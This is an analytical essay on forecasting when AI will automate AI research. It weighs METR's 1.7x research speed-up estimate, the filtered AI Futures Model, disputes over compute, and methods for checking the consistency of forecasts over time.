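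| Method | Median or central date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
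| A simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x in November | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives July or September, depending on how it treats uncertainty about its inputs. It measures progress in "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. It leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so its authors think the date is possible even if research gets no faster. The estimate from staff reports also leaves out further automation, but it could be too early because people may overrate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

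The filtered date came from the group's existing model. A computer runs the model many times with different settings, and each run is a possible history of AI progress. The group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In half of those runs, SAR arrives by February 2027.

They then added an earlier measurement, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, and kept only runs that matched both figures, which moved the dates later. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is fast, but the runs that reached 1.7x by November had usually climbed even faster. With the steepest runs removed, AI takes longer to reach SAR in those that remain.

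The filtered date is therefore sensitive to a single extra number and to any error in it. If the true figure in May was 1.1x rather than 1.4x, growth since then has been steeper and SAR should come sooner.

### Filter the model or replace it?

Filtering applies Bayes' rule inside the model. If the model is sound, the remaining runs are the ones a forecaster should use. But they are unusual, since only about 4% of runs reach 1.7x, and those runs combine settings that the modelers had thought unlikely.

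If the model has the wrong structure, the surviving runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model assumes that AI speeds up research a lot only once it is nearly as good as a human researcher, but fast, cheap coding help is actually enough. When someone measures a large speed-up, the filter will keep the runs in which AI is already close to human researchers, and the forecast date will be much too early.

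There is some evidence of such a problem in the median filtered run, where AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's findings make this claim about the present look doubtful, because its sources said that AI helps mainly as an assistant and cannot yet make the most important contributions by itself. The findings don't refute the claim, since an assistant could still have good taste but lack other abilities, such as carrying out a long project reliably. Anthropic could test the claim directly by asking researchers to choose between experiments proposed by AI and by colleagues, without telling them which is which, and recording how the chosen experiments turn out.

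Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in the model's settings and structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Until they find the cause, fully trusting a filtered version of the model would mean ignoring the failed check, but discarding the model would mean losing the only part of their work that describes in detail how automation feeds back into progress. A replacement built in a week may also contain worse mistakes.

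A forecaster can keep both the filtered model and a rival, and let the failed check set the weights. In the earlier example, trust in the model fell from 80% to 44%. Suppose the filtered model now gives SAR a 90% chance by the end of 2027, while the rival gives it 50% after the same news. Her forecast should be

0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 50% = 68%

If she had kept her old trust of 80%, she would have forecast 82%, so the failed check lowers her forecast by about 14 percentage points, even though the news brings SAR closer under both models. If she had filtered the model but ignored the rival model, she would have forecast 90%.

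The group's published forecast is closer to this mixture than to the raw filtered result, since they put SAR sometime in 2027 and not in February. But they don't say how much weight they gave each method, so a reader can't tell how much they discounted the model for failing.

The builders of any repaired model will also know about the 1.7x, so fitting that number doesn't show that the model is right. They should publish a predicted range for the next measurement before anyone makes it. By the spring of 2027, the filtered model's predictions about Anthropic's research should differ visibly from those of a mid-2028 extrapolation, though the difference may be hard to measure. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of publicly available models. It found that the abilities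 that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure, which will make failed predictions harder to spot.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The 1.7x figure depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Tadepalli disputes. He had largely endorsed the report in an earlier article, but later thought its readers had overlooked experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas before training a full model.

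METR had ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. Tadepalli notes that his own earlier calculation and one by Cotra assumed experimental compute had grown at its usual rate. He thinks it almost certainly grew faster, because more productive researchers can use more experiments.

Greenblatt's model gives a factor of 1.24x for doubling the growth of experimental compute. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of a doubling leaves only 1.15x for everything else together, so experimental compute alone could account for more than METR's guess leaves for all other causes. Dividing the total of 2x by 1.24x leaves 1.61x for AI and the remaining causes. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to matter about as much as AI's help with labour. If those were the only two causes, each would contribute 1.41x.

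If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly count the resulting acceleration as "due to AI". The distinction between better AI assistance and extra computing power still matters for a forecast, because a company can copy a better research assistant across its whole staff almost immediately, while extra computing power takes money, chips and electricity. If half of the acceleration came from a one-off shift of computing power toward experiments, progress over the next year will be slower than an extrapolation suggests.

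Anthropic presumably knows how much its experimental compute has grown. Publishing even a rough figure would do more to settle this dispute than another survey of its staff, whose answers imply that they would give up an implausible number of colleagues.

Tadepalli also counts Google DeepMind's recent catching up, with Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, as evidence that AI's help with research isn't yet decisive. He adds that DeepMind's published results on automating its research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

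This argument is weaker than the one about computing power. DeepMind has enormous resources of its own, and a company with a 2x acceleration for a year can still be overtaken by one that started a large training run at the right time. But the comparison is useful because the METR report covers only one company, and a forecaster who applies its figure to the whole industry needs some evidence that other companies are speeding up too. The 1.4x figure for all developers is a more cautious starting point for an industry-wide estimate.

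In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists most of these caveats and still considers the central finding significant, which seems right. Even a 1.3x or 1.4x acceleration attributable to AI would be a large effect for tools that barely existed three years ago. It would be at or above the top of the range Greenblatt expected, but it wouldn't justify a median of February 2027.

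### Faster research and superintelligence

Even if METR is right about both the speed and the cause, its report bears much more directly on some claims than on others. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research completely from the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

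He thinks the report is strong evidence for early automation, because AI is already speeding up research more, and improving faster, than he had expected. He finds only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. That requires a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI, and the loop has to be strong enough to speed up without continual increases in computing power.

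- **Better AI means more research labour.** Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and the amount of useful research labour seems to have risen far more than he would have expected from that. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did.
- **More labour means more research.** Experiments need computing power, so extra labour may run out of things to do. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that limited computing power would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only with larger training runs. He moved only slightly.
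- **More research means better AI.** Part of the acceleration in late 2025 apparently came from progress simply getting easier. He thinks this link is a bit stronger than he had believed.

Davidson thinks people who doubt that AI provided much extra labour can't easily dismiss the whole report. If progress doubled without that labour, research must be turning into better AI more easily than they thought, which also makes an explosion more likely. He accepts that this doesn't follow if other inputs, such as hiring or experimental compute, also grew unusually fast, and Tadepalli believes they did. So they disagree less about how to read the evidence than about how fast those inputs grew, which Anthropic could look up.

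Davidson is less confident in an explosion than the AI Futures Project appears to be, and says it might or might not happen. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the loop turned out to be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

Davidson's loop leaves open whether top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would soon follow a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the later step that Tadepalli doubts. The index that METR used contains tasks with clear answers, so we can't infer from a rise in it how well a SAR would do in fields such as medicine, law or management, where nobody can score the answers quickly.

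That doubt has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose two people accept the new evidence on research and give SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027. One thinks that if it does, there is a 70% chance of TED-AI before the end of the year, and so gives TED-AI before 2028 a 49% chance, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. The other expects a long wait for data from outside AI research, so she gives that last step 20%, and her forecast is 14%.

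## Checking consistency across questions and over time

A forecaster can find faults in her own numbers before the next measurement at Anthropic. She can ask herself the same question in different words and see whether her answers agree. She can also check whether her past forecasts moved by a sensible amount.

### The same question in different words

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers include several pairs of questions that ought to get matching answers. In the first round, in 2016, some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 40 years away. Others gave the probability of this happening within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Smaller milestones showed similar gaps. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports that researchers asked for a year gave AI a 50% chance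 of classifying images by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it a 50% chance by 2026.

The 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers, used both forms again and combined the results to get its headline year of 2047.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a much bigger difference.

| Survey round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
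|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| Published September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. In 2023, respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

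AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the random assignment means the two groups should have held similar opinions, so many respondents would probably have given incompatible dates if they had answered both questions.

One likely cause is that respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations, so they already had some hard cases in mind. Alexander suggests more generally that most of these researchers had never thought the matter through and made up an opinion on the spot. Small changes in wording can shift such opinions a lot. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers should therefore also quote 2098.

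### Why a detailed story feels likelier than its outline

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known experiment on this kind of error with professional forecasters. Their subjects were 115 analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

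This is the conjunction fallacy, since adding the invasion can only lower the probability. The analysts probably committed it because the invasion gave them a reason for the break. Those who saw only the outline had to think of a cause themselves and may not have found a convincing one.

A scenario such as *AI 2027* can have the same effect. The claim that a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 may sound far-fetched. It becomes easier to picture once the story includes China stealing the leading American company's model and both countries then racing to automate research, although each added event makes the whole story less likely. Eli Lifland acknowledges this trade-off in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is still worth working out specific hypotheses in detail, even unlikely ones.

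Critics can make the opposite mistake. When *AI 2027* came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that there was probably "some very small probability" that the future would go exactly as described. His later article, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeats that remark as the core of his criticism. The remark is true of any story that detailed, and the *AI 2027* authors would agree. But it doesn't bear on the date, because someone could give the full story a one-in-a-million chance and still give a superhuman coder in 2027 a 30% chance.

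A reader who notices that she rated the story as more likely than its outline can fix the contradiction by lowering her probability for the story, or by raising her probability for the outline if the story showed her a plausible route she had overlooked.

Counting cases helps people avoid judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group. When asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% did. A forecaster can do the same by imagining 100 futures and counting those in which each event happens.

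### A routine for finding contradictions

People also inflate probabilities when they judge rival outcomes one at a time. In a study by Craig Fox and Tversky, basketball fans estimated each remaining team's chance of winning a championship, and the probabilities for the eight teams added up to about 240%. Philip Tetlock found a similar effect when he asked political experts to work through detailed scenarios. The foxes, who otherwise forecast better than the hedgehogs, were more prone to it, perhaps because they easily imagine many different futures.

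A forecaster can look for such errors in her own numbers in about ten minutes:

1. **Ask the same thing in two forms.** Suppose she first names the year by which a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has a 50% chance of arriving, and says the end of 2033. A day later, without looking at that answer, she gives the chance of SAR by the end of 2033, and says 35%.
2. **Add up outcomes that exclude one another.** She gives 25% to SAR arriving before 2028, 30% to 2028–2030, 30% to 2031–2035, 20% to 2036–2050, and 20% to later or never. The total is 125%.
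3. **Reconcile the answers.** Dividing each figure by 1.25 brings the total to 100%, and spreading each period's probability evenly over its years gives about 58% by the end of 2033.

She now has three answers to the same question: 50%, 35% and 58%. Asking which of them she had reasons for is better than averaging them. If she gave 35% because a date so close felt strange, and 58% after thinking about each period separately, the 58% deserves more weight. The spread of 23 percentage points also gives her a rough idea of how firm her opinion is, so a ten-point change in her published forecast next month may be only noise.

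Reconciling her numbers protects her from the sure loss in the Dutch book argument, but the reconciled numbers can still all be wrong.

### Changes a forecaster can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied a similar idea to opinions that change over time in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had accepted for years, as an abstract argument, that advanced AI might be dangerous. The danger began to feel more real to him when systems such as GPT-4 appeared, even though he had expected them. He warned that people who are calm about AI now may become alarmed when they see more powerful systems, even if those systems do only what these people predicted.

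Someone who can foresee such a change should usually make it now. The rule is that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR by the end of 2028 a 20% chance. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the next big model will be impressive, in which case she would say 30%. Otherwise she would say 10%. Then

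0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

She already expects to say 26% on average, so she should say it today.

The rule limits how often anyone should expect to be dramatically persuaded. Someone who now gives an event a 10% chance should see at most a one-in-five chance of putting it at 50% or higher next year, because a fifth of 50% is already 10%. Someone who gives SAR in 2027 a 5% chance, but thinks there is a 50% chance that she will say 50% by the summer, should already be at 25% or more.

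However, the rule assumes that she expects her future self to respond sensibly. If she expects a vivid demonstration to frighten her more than it should, her future opinion is a poor guide, so she has no reason to adopt it early.

The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, such as SAR before 2030, and not to median dates. Suppose someone gives an event the same 2.3% chance every year. Her median date is 30 years away. If ten years pass without the event, it is still 30 years away, so it has moved ten years later although she has made no mistake. Over the same ten years, her probability of the event by the original date falls from 50% to 37%. She could not have lowered that probability in advance, because there was a 21% chance that the event would happen in those ten years and raise it to 100%.

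So forecasters could have been rational to keep saying that human-level AI was 30 years away, as in the old joke, but that depends on what happened in the meantime. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022, mostly with new respondents. According to Alexander, the typical forecast date was three years later in the second survey, even though AI had improved a great deal. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents still didn't expect this until 2027. Three judges thought that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

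Alexander thinks many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, and would have given the same number in any year. In his first grading, the 2016 forecasts looked excellent, because AI reached six milestones earlier than expected and six later. When he graded the 2022 forecasts the same way, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than expected and none later. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts looked good partly by luck, because AI happened to reach the moderately hard milestones after about the number of years that respondents habitually give.

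### How much should a forecast move?

Foreseeable drift is one fault, and swinging back and forth is another. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that can detect both, published in 2021. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, on average,

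total movement = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

The proof for one step is short. Call today's probability p and tomorrow's q, where q averages out to p. The average squared change is then the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is

p − p² − (average of q − average of q²) = average of q² − p²

which is the same. A sensible forecaster can therefore expect to change her mind a lot only if she ends up much surer than she began.

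Suppose a forecaster's probability for an event goes from 0.30 to 0.10, then to 0.35, then to 0.70. The changes are −0.20, +0.25 and +0.35, and their squares add up to 0.0400 + 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.225. Her uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the start and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at the end, so it hasn't fallen. Her squared changes already add up to more than the 0.21 that a person starting at 30% should expect by the time the answer is known, which is a sign of overreaction.

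It is only a weak sign, since new evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 7/9 chance of ever falling to 10%, and from there at most a 1/7 chance of climbing to 70%. She could therefore make both moves up to one time in nine and still be coherent.

Someone who reacts too slowly tends to produce the opposite pattern. If she climbs from 0.30 to 0.90 in six steps of 0.10, her movement is 0.06, but her uncertainty falls by 0.12. But the test can't identify every slow updater. If she ignores a year of evidence at 0.05 and then jumps to 0.50 in a day, her movement is 0.20 and her uncertainty rises, which is the same result as if she had overreacted to that day's news.

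### The AI Futures Project's medians

The AI Futures Project publishes unusually full records, so outsiders can apply these ideas to its forecasts. The table gives its two main forecasters' own medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), mostly from a history the project compiled in January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
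| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, across all the authors | As for Kokotajlo |

Each of the other milestones needs its own series of forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 between January and April 2026, while Kokotajlo's reached mid-2028. In November, the medians for SAR moved from the end of 2028 for Kokotajlo and about 2030 for Lifland to 2027 for both. Comparing April's median for the automated coder with November's for SAR would show a shift of about a year for Kokotajlo, but his SAR median had moved further than that in three months.

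Lifland's earlier record looks like the kind of drift Carlsmith described. His medians were 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, then 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. All five changes were toward earlier dates. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. In 2021 he was correcting for a bias toward early dates that he suspected among people who work on AI safety, and he may have corrected too much.

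After that, the medians moved later for most of a year and then earlier again. The Augenblick–Rabin test requires probabilities for one fixed event, such as TED-AI before 2028. A rough reading of Kokotajlo's forecasts gives 45% in April 2025, 20% in January 2026, 25% in April and 50% in November. (The first and third are guesses based on his medians, and the last is the middle of the group's range.) His movement is about 0.13, and his uncertainty hasn't fallen. But a coherent forecaster's probability could fall from 45% to 20% and then rise to 50% up to 27% of the time, so the series is little evidence that his forecasts are incoherent.

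Some of the movement also came from sources that the test doesn't separate. Lifland's change in July 2025 was partly due to corrections to the group's model, which an ideal Bayesian would never need to make. Elicitation noise adds more movement. In a comment on the April post, one reader compared his dates with the authors', withdrew the comparison after thinking more carefully, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

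Counting evidence twice can also make a forecast move too far. In April, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of how fast time horizons were growing, partly because of new models such as Claude Opus 4.6. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months. This second change is fair if he was impressed by something the model's measured horizon didn't capture, such as how well it handled messy work.

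### Overreaction or late correction?

In response to the November forecasts, Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions readers who said the METR report had made them feel physically ill. The charge is serious if people update a lot on evidence for early dates but would barely update on equally strong evidence for late ones. They had some evidence for late dates to consider. OpenAI's staff valued AI much less than the polls at Anthropic implied, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, urged forecasters to update on data from real work.

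However, unequal moves can be coherent. Under Kokotajlo's August model, the speed-up that his group later inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. Suppose that in August he gave SAR before 2028 a 30% chance, and would have raised it to 65% if he learned of a speed-up that large. What chance should he have given it after learning of a smaller one?

(30% − 0.04 × 65%) / 0.96 = 28.5%

A surprising result would raise the forecaster's estimate by 35 points, and the expected result would lower it by only 1.5. Someone who saw only the first change might think he was eager for bad news. A critic who accuses forecasters of treating evidence asymmetrically has to show that they gave different weight to evidence of similar strength. For instance, a forecaster who counts the emoji polls at Anthropic strongly in favor of an early date but ignores OpenAI's survey about much the same quantity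 should be able to say why.

People also overreact toward late dates. When Kokotajlo's median reached 2030 in November 2025, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo had moved his median by about two years and still described himself as very uncertain.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the other complaint, that many of the November updates were corrections people should have made months earlier, though he also worries that some have now gone too far. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its own document for Claude Opus 5.5, and that people at the leading companies had been saying similar things publicly. He made only minor changes himself, and says anyone who made a major one had made a mistake earlier.

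Even a good forecaster should sometimes see a result to which she gave a 4% chance, so that last claim is too strong. Forecasters could also reasonably wait for METR before accepting everything the companies said. Suppose a forecaster at 20% thinks Anthropic's own estimate doubles the odds of an early date, and METR's confirmation then triples them. She should go to 33% in September and 60% in November. If she stayed at 20% until METR reported and then jumped to 60%, only about a third of her change was late.

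A change that somebody announced in advance is a better comparison. In the Redwood Research post on Claude Mythos, Ryan Greenblatt said how much he would shorten his timelines if he came to believe in a fourfold labour uplift. His median for the automated coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI matching people at AI research from five years to about 2.5. He estimated that such an uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times faster, which is close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues inferred. In November, Lifland's median for SAR went from about three and a half years away to about one year or less. If he had halved the wait, as Greenblatt would for his second milestone, his median would have been in the second half of 2028. Lifland had other evidence, and SAR is not quite the same milestone, so the comparison doesn't show that he overreacted, but it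 does give him a specific difference to explain.

Four kinds of data would help tell the two faults apart.

| What to look at | If people overreacted | If people corrected late |
|---|---|---|
| Their next changes, when there is little new evidence | Partly back toward the old forecast | Further in the same direction |
| When the decisive evidence became public | Around the time they moved | Weeks or months before |
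| Forecasters who had studied that evidence earlier | Had moved less far | Had already moved about as far |
| Changes they had announced in advance | Smaller than the real change | About as large, but due earlier |

The AI Futures Project's record shows some of both patterns. Its forecasts moved to later dates in 2025 and back toward earlier ones in 2026, which suggests the 2025 change went too far. After moving earlier in April 2026, they moved slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November, which fits a late correction. But new evidence arrived throughout, so neither pattern is conclusive.

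The date on which a forecaster publishes a change can also mislead readers about its cause. In 2025, when Greenblatt moved his forecast to a later date, a reader asked whether he was overreacting to the release of GPT-5. The reply, in the comments on Redwood Research's site, was that most of the change had other causes and the release was only the occasion for writing up a year's updates. Such cases would be much easier to judge if forecasters published a few dated probabilities every month.

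Even a hundred such records from November would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests. The people involved were all responding to the same report, and Mother Jones describes those most worried about AI as a small world. Researchers would have to follow many forecasters through many pieces of news, in both directions, to tell whether this group usually overreacts.

Forecasters could use the analysis that Anthropic has promised to publish as a clear test of their consistency. Before it appears, they could publish the probability they would give to SAR in 2027 if the analysis found that AI's contribution to the speed-up was about 1.2x, 1.5x or 2x. Suppose a forecaster would say 35%, 50% and 75%, and gives those results chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. Her weighted average is 53%. If her current forecast is 65%, she already expects to lower it, so she should lower it now.
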